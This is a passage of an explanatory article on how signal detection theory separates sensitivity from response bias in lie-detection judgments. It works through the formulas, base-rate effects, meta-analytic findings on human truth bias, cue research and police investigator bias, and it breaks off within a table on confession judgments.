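# Sensitivity and Response Bias in Judgments of Deception, by People and by AI Graders

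## Separating the ability to detect lies from the tendency to suspect them

Deception detection is the task of deciding whether a speaker's statement is a lie. Psychologists study it mainly through experiments in which some participants, the speakers, tell lies and truths, often on video, and others, the judges, answer "lie" or "truth" to each statement. Developers of AI systems also use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to judge whether what an AI system wrote was honest. The most common measure for both human and AI judges is the percentage of correct answers.

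*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reports that people judge only about 54% of statements correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. But very different judges can get the same score. Suppose two judges each hear 100 lies and 100 truths. Judge A says "lie" to 54 of the lies and 46 of the truths, while Judge B says "lie" to only 10 of the lies and 2 of the truths. Both are right 108 times out of 200, or 54%. Judge A suspects about half of the speakers and can hardly tell lies from truths. Judge B rarely accuses anyone, but 10 of the 12 accusations are right. Judge B seems to have some real ability to detect lies, which the percentage hides because Judge B is extremely reluctant to say "lie".

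Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating the ability to detect lies from the tendency to suspect them. Psychologists first used it to study perception, in experiments where listeners reported whether they had heard a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among its many later uses, along with medical diagnosis, jury decisions and the inspection of factory goods. In each of these, someone has to sort cases into two kinds using imperfect evidence.

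### Four outcomes and a threshold

The theory calls one kind of case the signal and the other kind noise. In deception research the lie is usually the signal, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker lies | hit | miss |
| Speaker is honest | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of deceptive statements that the judge calls deceptive. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest statements that the judge calls deceptive. These two rates determine the rest of the table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

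The theory assumes that each statement leaves the judge with an impression of how false it seems. It treats this impression as a single number, usually called the evidence, which nobody observes directly. If the judge has any ability to detect lies, lies seem falser than truths on average. But some lies sound plausible, some honest people sound shifty, and the same recording may strike the same judge differently on two occasions. Over many statements, the evidence therefore forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for lies somewhat higher on the scale than the curve for truths.

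The judge says "lie" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. The hit rate is the proportion of the lie curve beyond the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of the truth curve beyond it. Lowering the criterion catches more liars but also accuses more honest speakers, and raising it does the opposite. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that hits can go up while false alarms go down only if the two curves overlap less. Their overlap reflects sensitivity, which is how well the judge separates lies from truths, while the position of the criterion reflects response bias, a tendency towards one of the two answers.

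The distinction matters in practice because poor sensitivity and response bias need different remedies. In 1949 the head of a radiologists' society pointed out that different radiologists classified the same X-ray differently, which disturbed the profession until researchers traced part of the disagreement to differences in bias. In another of Stanislaw and Todorov's examples, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, so trying to improve their eyesight or attention would not help. Training people to detect lies raises the same problem. If trained judges catch more lies, they may have become better at telling lies from truths, or they may simply have become more suspicious of everybody.

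### The formulas

To recover the two quantities from H and F, one first converts each rate into a z-score. The z-score of a proportion is the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. The function Φ goes the other way, from a z-score back to a proportion. The three measures are:

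d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Suppose the truth curve has mean 0 and the lie curve has mean d′ ("d-prime"), both with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's threshold is t. The share of truths beyond t is Φ(−t), so z(F) = −t. The share of lies beyond t is Φ(d′ − t), so z(H) = d′ − t. The first formula subtracts z(F) from z(H), which cancels t and leaves d′, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, wherever the judge put the threshold. With the same substitution, the second formula becomes c = t − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold. A judge with c = 0 favours neither answer. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, expresses sensitivity on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

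The formulas give Judge A a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0, and Judge B a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 1.67. If the model is right, Judge B is nearly four times as sensitive as Judge A, even though both judges have the same percentage correct.

Here a positive c means a lean towards "truth" and a negative c a lean towards "lie", but not all papers follow this convention. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, add that the sign also flips if a researcher treats the truth as the signal, or reads the bias straight off the intercept of the regression model, which equals −c. Whatever sign a paper prints, the judge leans towards "truth" if H and F add up to less than 1.

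Data from a lie-detection task illustrate the calculation. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, a computational notebook that accompanies their article, use a synthetic copy of data from a published experiment in which 106 judges each saw 20 lies and 20 truths. One judge had 9 hits and 2 false alarms, so H = 0.45 and F = 0.10. The corresponding z-scores are −0.126 and −1.282, which give d′ = 1.16 and c = 0.70. Another judge also had 9 hits but 4 false alarms, which lowers d′ to 0.72 and c to 0.48. The judges' hit rates alone would not show this difference.

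The judges as a group were right 49.9% of the time, and their mean d′ was 0.007, so they could not tell lies from truths. However, their mean c was 0.25, and they said "lie" to about 41% of the statements although half were lies. They had a clear preference for answering "truth", which their accuracy alone does not show.

In a small experiment, a judge may accuse none of 20 honest speakers. The false-alarm rate is then 0, and its z-score is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. The most common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of statements of that kind, so 0 out of 20 becomes 0.025. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this correction biases the estimate of sensitivity. Another correction, which may work better, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of lies and to the number of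 truths, before dividing. Neither correction makes up for having little data, so a very high d′ from a handful of statements deserves some suspicion.

The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the criterion even though the judge's ability stays the same.

### Two judges with the same ability

Comparing two judges with the same sensitivity shows how the criterion affects accuracy. Suppose both have a d′ of 1, which is high for this task. The neutral judge has c = 0, while the trusting judge has c = 1 and so needs much more evidence before saying "lie".

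| | Neutral judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 69% | 31% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 7% |
| Accuracy when 50% of statements are lies | 69% | 62% |
| Accuracy when 5% of statements are lies | 69% | 90% |

On a set with equal numbers of lies and truths, the trusting judge scores seven points lower, entirely because of where that judge sets the criterion. Accuracy on such a set is highest when the criterion is midway between the curves.

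Now let only 5% of the statements be lies. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two kinds of correct answer. If p is the base rate, the share of statements that are deceptive, then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

In a set of 1,000 statements with 50 lies, the trusting judge catches 15 lies and correctly believes 887 of the 950 honest statements, for a total of 902 correct answers. The neutral judge catches 35 lies but wrongly accuses 293 honest speakers, for a total of 692. The change in the mix of statements turns the trusting judge's seven-point deficit into a twenty-one-point lead, although neither judge's ability or threshold has changed.

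Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability*, point out that when most of the messages are honest, a judge who tends to believe people will probably score above 50%, which gives a false impression of ability. If 5% of the messages are lies, a judge who always says "truth" is right 95% of the time and beats both judges in the table. Researchers usually guard against this by presenting equal numbers of lies and truths, or by averaging the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on truths. Judges then can't raise their scores by favouring the more common answer, but favouring either answer still lowers their scores, which is why the trusting judge still looks less able on the balanced set. The difference H − F, which some researchers use as a "corrected" hit rate, has the same defect.

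The trusting judge's bias can still be sensible when lies are rare. A judge who wants as many correct answers as possible should say "lie" only when the evidence favours a lie by more than the prior odds favour honesty. If 5% of statements are lies, those odds are 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is the height of the lie curve divided by the height of the truth curve, and its natural logarithm equals c × d′. With a d′ of 1, the best c is therefore ln 19, or about 2.9. A judge with that criterion catches fewer than one lie in a hundred and is right just over 95% of the time, so even this fairly able judge is barely more accurate than one who never says "lie".

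People who judge deception rarely care only about how many judgments they get right. An investigator may care far more about missing a liar than about briefly doubting an honest witness. Zloteanu and Vuorre give forensic work as a setting where judges may accept more false alarms for this reason. The best criterion depends on the base rate of lying and on how harmful each kind of error is. Higher sensitivity allows fewer misses at the same rate of false alarms.

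### Tracing an ROC curve from confidence ratings

The neutral judge and the trusting judge could well be the same person using a different criterion on different days. If we plot the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis, the two judges are points on a single curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every other criterion adds another point to it. With no sensitivity, the curve is the diagonal, because any increase in the hit rate comes with an equal increase in the false-alarm rate. The greater the sensitivity, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner.

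Asking people to adopt a dozen different thresholds in turn would be tedious, and confidence ratings make it unnecessary. Instead of a bare "lie" or "truth", the judge rates each statement, say from 1 (surely true) to 4 (surely a lie). A judge with a d′ of 1 might sort 100 lies and 100 truths like this:

| Rating | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| 4, surely a lie | 31 | 7 |
| 3, probably a lie | 38 | 24 |
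| 2, probably true | 24 | 38 |
| 1, surely true | 7 | 31 |

The researcher first counts only a rating of 4 as "lie", which gives a hit rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, the same as the trusting judge's. Counting 3 and 4 as "lie" gives 69% and 31%, the same as the neutral judge's. Counting everything except 1 as "lie" gives 93% and 69%, the rates of a very suspicious judge. A scale with r ratings produces r − 1 such pairs of rates, because a threshold can fall between any two neighbouring ratings.

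The area under the curve summarizes sensitivity across all thresholds. For a d′ of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.707), or 0.76. Joining the three points and the two corners with straight lines gives 0.74, because the true curve lies above each line. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore recommend fitting a smooth curve that assumes normal distributions. The distributions can differ in width, and the slope of the fit shows whether they do, which plain lie-or-truth answers cannot show.

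Confidence ratings help only to the extent that a judge's confidence tracks accuracy. *Confidence* here means certainty about a particular answer, and researchers long believed that it could not help distinguish correct lie judgments from incorrect ones. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* disputes that belief on theoretical grounds. If judges can tell liars from truth-tellers at all, judgments based on evidence far beyond the threshold should be correct more often than those based on evidence that barely crosses it, and judges should be more confident in them. Empirical results are mixed. Where confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the extra points from the ratings fall on the straight lines joining the judge's basic lie-or-truth point to the two corners of the plot, and the ratings add nothing to what the lie-or-truth answers already show.

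### Choosing the lie from a pair

Another approach changes the task to reduce the influence of the criterion. The judge receives two statements, one of them a lie, and has to pick the lie. Even someone who finds everybody credible has to pick the statement that seems less credible. A general inclination to believe people affects both statements equally, so the choice depends only on which one produced more evidence of deception.

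A judge's expected score on pairs can be calculated from the two curves. The difference between the evidence from a random lie and the evidence from a random truth has a mean of d′ and, because the variances add, a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever that difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). This is also the formula for the AUC, so the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie seems more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth. On pairs, Judge A from the opening example would be right about 56% of the time and Judge B about 71%. Testing on pairs would therefore distinguish the two judges, who both scored 54% in that example, with no need to estimate a criterion.

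Scores on pairs and scores on single statements are therefore on different scales. A person with a d′ of 1 scores 76% on pairs but at most 69% on a balanced set of single statements, so a researcher who switched from single statements to pairs could report an improvement even though the person's ability to detect lies hadn't changed.

Judges can still be biased when they compare statements in pairs. Stanislaw and Todorov say the method requires that the judge favour none of the alternatives beforehand, and a judge who tends to pick the first statement doesn't meet that condition. Randomising the order keeps this habit from systematically favouring lies or truths, but the judge still gets fewer answers right than they would without it.

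The term "two-alternative forced choice" is also used for two different tasks. Strictly, it means presenting two statements at once. Zloteanu and Vuorre use it for a task in which judges saw one video at a time and answered "lie" or "truth". The criterion matters as much in that task as in any other judgment of a single statement. Readers therefore have to check how many statements the judge saw before each answer. In deception research it was nearly always one. Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, only four had to choose between a speaker's lie and the same speaker's truth.

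## What meta-analyses of human lie detection show

Judges in deception research nearly always assess one statement at a time, so their scores depend both on how well they tell lies from truths and on where they set the criterion for calling a statement a lie. A meta-analysis can separate the two influences if it records accuracy on lies and on truths separately. Bond and DePaulo could do this for 207 groups of judges. Their review is still the usual source for the claim that people are barely better than chance at detecting lies.

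### The studies behind the 54%

Bond and DePaulo found 206 English-language documents available to them before September 2005, 73 of them unpublished and the oldest from 1941. In these studies, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 statements by 4,435 speakers. A typical experiment had about 41 judges, mostly college students, who each assessed 16 statements by 16 different speakers. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds.

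Bond and DePaulo included only studies that measured how well judges told lies from truths, which ruled out experiments that presented only lies or only truths. They also excluded judges who had been trained or told what to look for, who already knew the speaker, or who had a polygraph record or other systematic aid. All speakers and judges were at least 17 years old. The 54% figure therefore describes unaided people judging strangers on the spot, from what the strangers say and how they behave. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a lie days or months later, through physical evidence or from a third party, and the figure doesn't describe how well they do that.

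In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, 292 groups of judges classified statements as lies or truths. The average group was right 53.98% of the time, or 53.46% when more precise results get more weight. Half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%, while the worst scored 31% and the best 73%. The extreme scores came from small experiments. In the largest experiment, 161 judges made 10,304 judgments and were right 54.30% of the time. Bond and DePaulo estimate that sampling error accounts for 45% of the variance between groups, which leaves a true standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points, so sampling error is the most plausible explanation when a study reports 70%.

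In the 207 groups with separate figures for truths and lies, judges correctly classified 61.34% of the truths and 47.55% of the lies. The average of the two is 54.45%, slightly above the figure for all 292 groups. Judges answered "truth" about 57% of the time, or 55% in the weighted analysis, although only half of the statements were true in most experiments.

### Why people do better on truths than on lies

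Researchers call the gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 48% on lies the veracity effect. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, attributes it to truth bias, and the arithmetic supports this. Judges who learned nothing from the statements and said "truth" at random 56.9% of the time would have been right about 56.9% of the truths and 43.1% of the lies. The real judges did about 4.4 points better on both. The gap of almost 14 points follows entirely from how often the judges said "truth", and the extra 4.4 points reflect their ability to tell truths from lies.

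The judges caught 48% of lies, compared with the 43% they would have caught by guessing "lie" at random as often as they actually said it. This is a fairer comparison than a coin toss, which would catch half of the lies but also accuse half of the honest speakers. A hit rate below 50% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that liars mislead people.

A single experiment can show the same pattern much more strongly. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, 394 judges each assessed one statement, and 67% of them said "truth". They were right about 69% of the truths and 35% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 52%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.12 and a c of about 0.44. Compared with Bond and DePaulo's average, these judges were far more inclined to believe and somewhat less able to tell lies from truths. Overall accuracy differs by only two points, so on its own it would suggest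 that the two results were nearly the same.

### What truth bias costs

A stronger claim is that truth bias also explains why people's total accuracy is so low. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* defends a version of this, in which people are truth-biased and therefore insensitive to deception. With the formulas for d′ and c, we can calculate how much of the poor performance comes from bias and how much from low sensitivity.

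The hit rate is 0.4755 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.6134 = 0.3866. Their z-scores are −0.061 and −0.288, which gives

d′ = −0.061 + 0.288 ≈ 0.23

c = −½ (−0.061 − 0.288) ≈ 0.17

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each of the 207 groups and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. The lie curve and the truth curve are therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The judges' criterion is slightly off the midpoint between them, in the direction that favors judging statements truthful.

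On a balanced set, a judge does best with a criterion at the midpoint and scores Φ(d′/2). For the mean d′ in this literature, Bond and DePaulo put this maximum at 54.79%. The judges averaged 54.45%, so a neutral criterion would have gained them about a third of a percentage point. If we use the two pooled rates instead, the maximum is 54.51% and the gain is less than a tenth of a point. The first estimate is larger because some groups were much more biased than the average group, in one direction or the other.

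The cost is low because accuracy changes very little as the criterion moves away from the midpoint, at least at first. On a balanced set,

accuracy = ½ + ½ [Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)].

When d′ is small, moving c away from 0 multiplies the part of the score above 50% by about e^(−c²/2). With a c of 0.17, judges keep more than 98% of their margin over chance. They would keep about 88% with a c of 0.5 and 61% with a c of 1.

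A fairly able judge, with a d′ of 1 and the average criterion (c) of 0.17, would be right 69% of the time. To score only 54%, the same judge would need a c of about 1.84, and would then catch only 9% of the lies and answer "truth" about 95% of the time. But people in these experiments answered "truth" about 57% of the time.

These averages could hide strong biases in individual judges. If half of the judges nearly always said "truth" and the other half nearly always said "lie", the average would look neutral even though bias was lowering every judge's accuracy. A later data set makes this unlikely. Levine et al. (2021) analysed 19,348 judgments that 50 people made of one another's answers to short questions. The judges were right 55% of the time and said "truth" 63% of the time. The standard deviation of the "truth" rate across judges was 9 points, so a judge who said "truth" 95% of the time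 would have been more than three standard deviations above the mean.

Their figures imply a d′ of about 0.27 and a c of about 0.33. Even with this larger bias, a neutral criterion would have raised accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points. Pooling judges with different criteria also leads to an underestimate of d′, but only by about 3% with this amount of variation. People's poor overall accuracy is therefore due to low sensitivity, and truth bias explains why they do better on truths than on lies.

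### Accuracy d is not d′

Bond and DePaulo also report an "accuracy d" of about 0.40, which is easy to mistake for d′. Both express the difference between lies and truths in standard deviations, but d′ uses the standard deviation of the evidence across statements, while accuracy d usually uses the standard deviation of scores across judges. Bond and DePaulo took the percentage of truths that a group judged to be true, subtracted the percentage of lies it judged to be true, and divided the result by the standard deviation across judges. Where judges rated honesty on a scale, Bond and DePaulo used mean ratings instead of percentages.

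The spread across judges depends partly on how many statements each judge assesses. Identical judges, all with the average hit rate and false-alarm rate, would still get different scores by luck. If each assessed 8 lies and 8 truths, luck would give each rate a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the 8.9-point difference between the rates would give an accuracy d of 0.51. With 32 lies and 32 truths, the standard deviation would halve and accuracy d would double to 1.02, although d′ would still be 0.23 and the judges would be no better at detecting lies. Real judges also differ in how readily they believe people, which widens the spread and lowers accuracy d.

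Three earlier reviews found values of 0.86, 1.07 and 1.14 on this measure, which are large by the standards of social psychology. Bond and DePaulo's weighted mean of 0.39 is less than half as large, but it still exceeds about 60% of the average effects in 474 areas of social-psychological research. Levine et al. cite the value of 0.40 to argue against rounding 54% down to chance. They are right that the difference from 50% is reliable, but a small advantage can be very reliable across thousands of judges while a single verdict remains weak evidence. Among groups that saw equal numbers of lies and truths, 55.84% of the statements judges called lies were lies, and 54.12% of the statements they called true were true.

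### What varies between studies

Judges' suspicion varied more from study to study than their ability did. After removing sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimate that the standard deviation between studies is 8.1 percentage points for the share of "truth" answers and 4.5 for the percentage correct. They also found a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Groups that caught more of the liars tended to believe fewer of the honest speakers. If the groups had differed mainly in sensitivity, those that did better on lies would also have done better on truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the differences in accuracy on lies and on truths come largely from the response threshold.

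The share of "truth" answers was almost unrelated to the percentage correct, with a correlation of −0.008. This fits the calculation that a moderate bias reduces accuracy very little. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because a strong bias in either direction lowers accuracy on a balanced set, and a correlation can miss a relationship that rises and then falls.

Percentage correct and d′ correlated at 0.988. Bond and DePaulo call the two measures virtually interchangeable for comparing accuracy across studies, which they consider heartening news for the many researchers who have reported only percentages. Such a high correlation would be expected because most groups had low sensitivity and a moderate criterion, and in that range accuracy rises almost in a straight line with d′. Bond and DePaulo also scored each group by averaging its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on truths,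 so an unequal mix of statements could not distort the comparison. Under these conditions, researchers can use old percentages to rank studies by their judges' average sensitivity.

Researchers can't safely rank individual judges by percentage correct in the same way, because an individual may lean much further than any group average. Judge A and Judge B in the opening example both scored 54% with very different sensitivities, which is compatible with a correlation of 0.988 across groups. The correlation is also no reason to trust raw percentages from sets in which lies are rare. And a researcher can't work out the criterion from percentage correct alone, but needs it to predict who will be wrongly accused and who will be wrongly believed.

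*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* found much the same in a reanalysis of 14 experiments from five countries, with 2,349 judges and 32,776 judgments. Percentage correct and sensitivity were again almost perfectly correlated, though they gave very different impressions of how well people had done. The raw and signal-detection measures of bias diverged and supported competing accounts of the judges' errors. The paper recommends reporting both kinds of measure.

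Bond and DePaulo's comparisons between experimental conditions are more informative when we separate sensitivity from response bias. The table gives the averages they report across studies, with values of d′ and c calculated from those averages. The calculated values are approximate because the two averages in each row come from overlapping but not identical sets of studies.

| Condition | "Truth" answers | Correct | d′ | c |
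|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video without sound | 52.2% | 50.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Speaker has no special motive to be believed | 57.2% | 53.4% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Speaker is motivated to be believed | 53.4% | 53.9% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Judge has no relevant expertise | 55.7% | 53.3% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Judge has relevant expertise | 52.3% | 54.5% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
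| Judge is talking with the speaker | 65.3% | 52.3% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Judge watches the speaker talk with someone else | 55.5% | 54.1% | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Sensitivity differs most clearly between judges who can hear the speaker and judges who can't. With silent video, people can hardly tell lies from truths. Experiments that compared the media directly found the same difference, and also found that people do better with a written transcript than with silent video. This is some evidence that people's limited ability to detect lies comes mainly from speech rather than from faces and gestures.

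Experts whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were more suspicious than other people. They were also slightly more sensitive in the table, but that advantage disappears when Bond and DePaulo adjust for other differences between the studies. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, the experts did no better. People who were talking with the speaker were much more trusting than onlookers, both across studies and in direct experiments. The experiments found no significant difference in how well the two groups told lies from truths, so the lower accuracy of conversation partners in the table may come from other differences between the studies.

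Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. In the model, this moves both curves towards "lie" and leaves the distance between them about the same. Judges who keep the same threshold will then accuse more people, and the calculated criterion, c, will fall just as it would if they had become more suspicious. The hit and false-alarm rates therefore can't show whether the judges changed or the speakers as a whole came across differently. For the same reason, Bond and DePaulo leave open how much of the overall truth bias comes from trusting judges and how much from speakers who succeed in appearing honest.

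### When the share of lies changes

Almost nine in ten groups in the meta-analysis judged equal numbers of lies and truths. Most everyday statements are honest, so the 54% figure is not a good estimate of how often people are right outside the laboratory. The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed predicting accuracy for other proportions of lies and truths with a weighted average, the same one used earlier for the neutral and trusting judges.

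With Bond and DePaulo's rates, the model predicts 54.4% when half of the statements are true. When nine in ten are true, it predicts

0.9 × 61.34% + 0.1 × 47.55% ≈ 60.0%.

Accuracy rises linearly from 47.6% when every statement is a lie to 61.3% when every statement is true. The slope is 1 − (H + F), which is positive for any judge biased towards "truth" by the measure used here and zero for an unbiased judge. For a judge biased towards "lie", the slope is negative, so accuracy falls as true statements become more common.

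Accuracy rises to 60% when nine statements in ten are true, but the judges' sensitivity hasn't changed. The score is still poor, because a judge who always says "truth" would get 90%. Suppose people with these average rates hear 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. They will catch about 48 of the lies and wrongly accuse about 348 honest speakers, so only 12% of their accusations will be correct. To be right as often as possible in this setting, they would need to be far less suspicious, even though they seem slightly too trusting in the laboratory.

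The usual definition of truth bias can hide that reversal. Levine measures truth bias as the proportion of all messages that a judge considers honest, and says it has always been above 50% in his research. By that measure, a person who believes 60% of statements is truth-biased. But if 90% of the statements are true, the same person greatly underestimates how many are true. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis using truth-default theory, Levine's theory that people presume honesty unless something prompts them to doubt it. It covers truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the standard 50–50 mixture of truths and lies.

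In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises linearly with the proportion of truths. They varied that proportion in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61. It made no difference whether the judges took part in the conversation or only observed it.

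The comparison between participants and observers matters because of a dispute over interpersonal deception theory. The theory treats deception as an exchange in which both sides adjust to each other, and holds that people are sensitive to whether others are telling the truth. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015) defends the theory against the Park–Levine account, in which truth bias makes people insensitive and base rates matter whether or not the judge takes part.

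A straight line shows that the judges' hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed much the same as the mixture of lies and truths changed, but not whether the judges are sensitive to lies. The slope depends on the lean towards "truth", while sensitivity shows in how far above 50% the line passes when lies and truths are equally common. The trusting judge in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1, would go from 31% correct when everything is a lie to 93% when everything is true. That line is much steeper than the one for Bond and DePaulo's average judges, but the trusting judge is about four times as sensitive.

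Those rates might differ outside an experiment. Bond and DePaulo predict accuracy of roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does, but only if people are no more suspicious where lying is common. They doubt this assumption because people have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars who can choose will prefer to lie where others are trusting. Laboratory judges must also judge every statement, whereas people in ordinary conversation accept much of what they hear without considering whether it is true. Bond and DePaulo therefore think their figure for "truth" answers may understate how often people believe others in daily life.

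### Why sensitivity is low

d′ may be only 0.24 because judges look for the wrong signs of lying, or because lies produce few signs to find. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared these explanations in four linked meta-analyses. It used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how people use observable cues to judge something they can't observe directly. Here, a cue is any observable feature of the speaker or the statement. Each cue can be correlated with actual lying and with judges' belief that the speaker is lying, and the strength of each correlation can be measured.

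Liars give fewer details, with a correlation of −0.20 between detail and lying. Judges are also more likely to suspect statements with few details, and the correlation between detail and suspicion is −0.37. Detail is a valid cue, but judges rely on it more heavily than its validity warrants.

Hartwig and Bond's first meta-analysis, of 66 cues in 153 samples of speakers, shows that people don't judge deception in the way they say they do. When researchers ask people how they recognize a liar, the most common answer is that liars avoid eye contact, including in 51 of the 58 countries in one survey. Gaze aversion is not a valid sign of lying, so the survey seemed to support the idea that people look for the wrong things. In the meta-analysis, however, eye contact correlated only −0.15 with judged deception. Judges were much more influenced by whether a speaker seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent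 (0.49), and by whether the story was plausible.

The next two meta-analyses compared the cues that influence judges with the cues that accompany real lies. Across 57 cues, a cue's correlation with judgments of deception and its correlation with actual deception were themselves correlated at 0.59. Within 25 samples where researchers had measured both, the figure was 0.72. There was no sign that people mistake evidence of honesty for evidence of lying. The main difference was that cues correlated more strongly with judgments of deception (0.25 on average, in absolute size) than with actual deception (0.09).

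In practice a judge may combine several cues, so the fourth meta-analysis looked at how well groups of cues predicted lying and how well they predicted judgments. The lens model expresses the accuracy of judgments as a product of three correlations:

accuracy = (predictability of lying from cues) × (predictability of judgments from cues) × (match between the two predictions)

0.21 ≈ 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

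Lying is hard to predict from the cues, judgments are easier to predict, and the two predictions agree closely. According to the equation, if judges gave every cue the ideal relative weight, so that the match rose to 1, accuracy would increase only from 0.21 to 0.23. If their judgments followed the cues with perfect consistency, accuracy would be 0.33. If lying were as predictable as the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where predictability averages 0.80, accuracy would reach 0.47 with no change in the judges.

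The match of 0.93 is less certain than the other figures. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers instead of measuring it directly. This assumes that the errors in predicting lies are unrelated to the errors in predicting judgments. If the errors are as strongly related as those found in other fields, the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86.

The 0.21 is also a questionable starting point, because it is a correlation converted from accuracy d and so depends on the spread across judges. Calculated directly from the hit rate and false-alarm rate, the correlation between a single answer and the truth is only about 0.09. These problems don't affect the 0.36 for the predictability of lying, which involves no judges, or the overlap between cues in the second and third meta-analyses. The evidence that cues are weak is therefore stronger than the evidence for the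 exact breakdown.

A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77, so an ideal judge who combined the measured cues would be right about 65% of the time on a balanced set. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, later analyzed 144 samples containing 26,866 messages from 9,380 liars and truth-tellers. They tested whether lies become easier to detect in conditions closer to real investigations, as some critics of laboratory research had argued. They found that the theoretical limit on accuracy from combining cues was no more than 70%.

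Weak cues thus limit how well lies can be detected, but people achieve only about a third of the sensitivity that the cues would allow. Part of the shortfall probably comes from inconsistency, since a judge may respond to the same cue differently from one statement to the next. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to people, because a statistical model uses careful measurements of each cue and weights fitted to known lies and truths, while a judge has to notice everything while hearing a statement once, in less than a minute.

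These findings suggest that teaching people which cues to look for will help only a little. Levine (2018) describes an industry that sells such training, much of it online and focused on nonverbal behaviour. Hartwig and Bond instead recommend making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, for example by changing how an interviewer questions them. In signal detection terms, that would move the two curves further apart before the judge makes a decision.

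## Experiments that change how suspicious judges are

Police work, training courses and warnings about liars can make judges more likely to say "lie". If an experiment reports accuracy separately for lies and truths, we can calculate whether sensitivity (d′), the criterion (c) or both changed.

### Police officers and the presumption of guilt

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario videos of eight male suspects, four of them guilty, denying a crime. The study compared the officers with 20 untrained students and 20 students trained in the Reid technique, a method popular with American police that treats certain kinds of speech and body language as signs of lying. Judges with more training and experience said more often that a suspect was lying (c moved towards "lie"), but they were no better at telling the guilty from the innocent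 (d′ did not change). Psychologists call the officers' tendency to answer "lie" investigator bias. The officers were also more confident than either group of students.

A guilty suspect who denies a crime is lying, so the officers might have distrusted what people say or presumed that suspects are guilty. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, separated these explanations by using confessions. They filmed prison inmates confessing to the crimes they were in prison for, and making up confessions to other inmates' crimes from a description of one or two sentences. Students and police investigators then judged ten confessions by ten different men, five true and five false. A judge who distrusts speakers should reject many of these confessions, while a judge who presumes guilt should accept them.

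Kassin and colleagues treat the true confession as the signal. In the table, false confessions count as lies, to match the terms used so far, so the hit rate is the share of false confessions that judges rejected. The values of d′ and c come from each group's average rates.

| Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, video | 50% | 44% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Police, video | 26% | 42% | −0.43 | 0.42 |
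| Students, sound only | 58% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Police, sound only | 39% | 30% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
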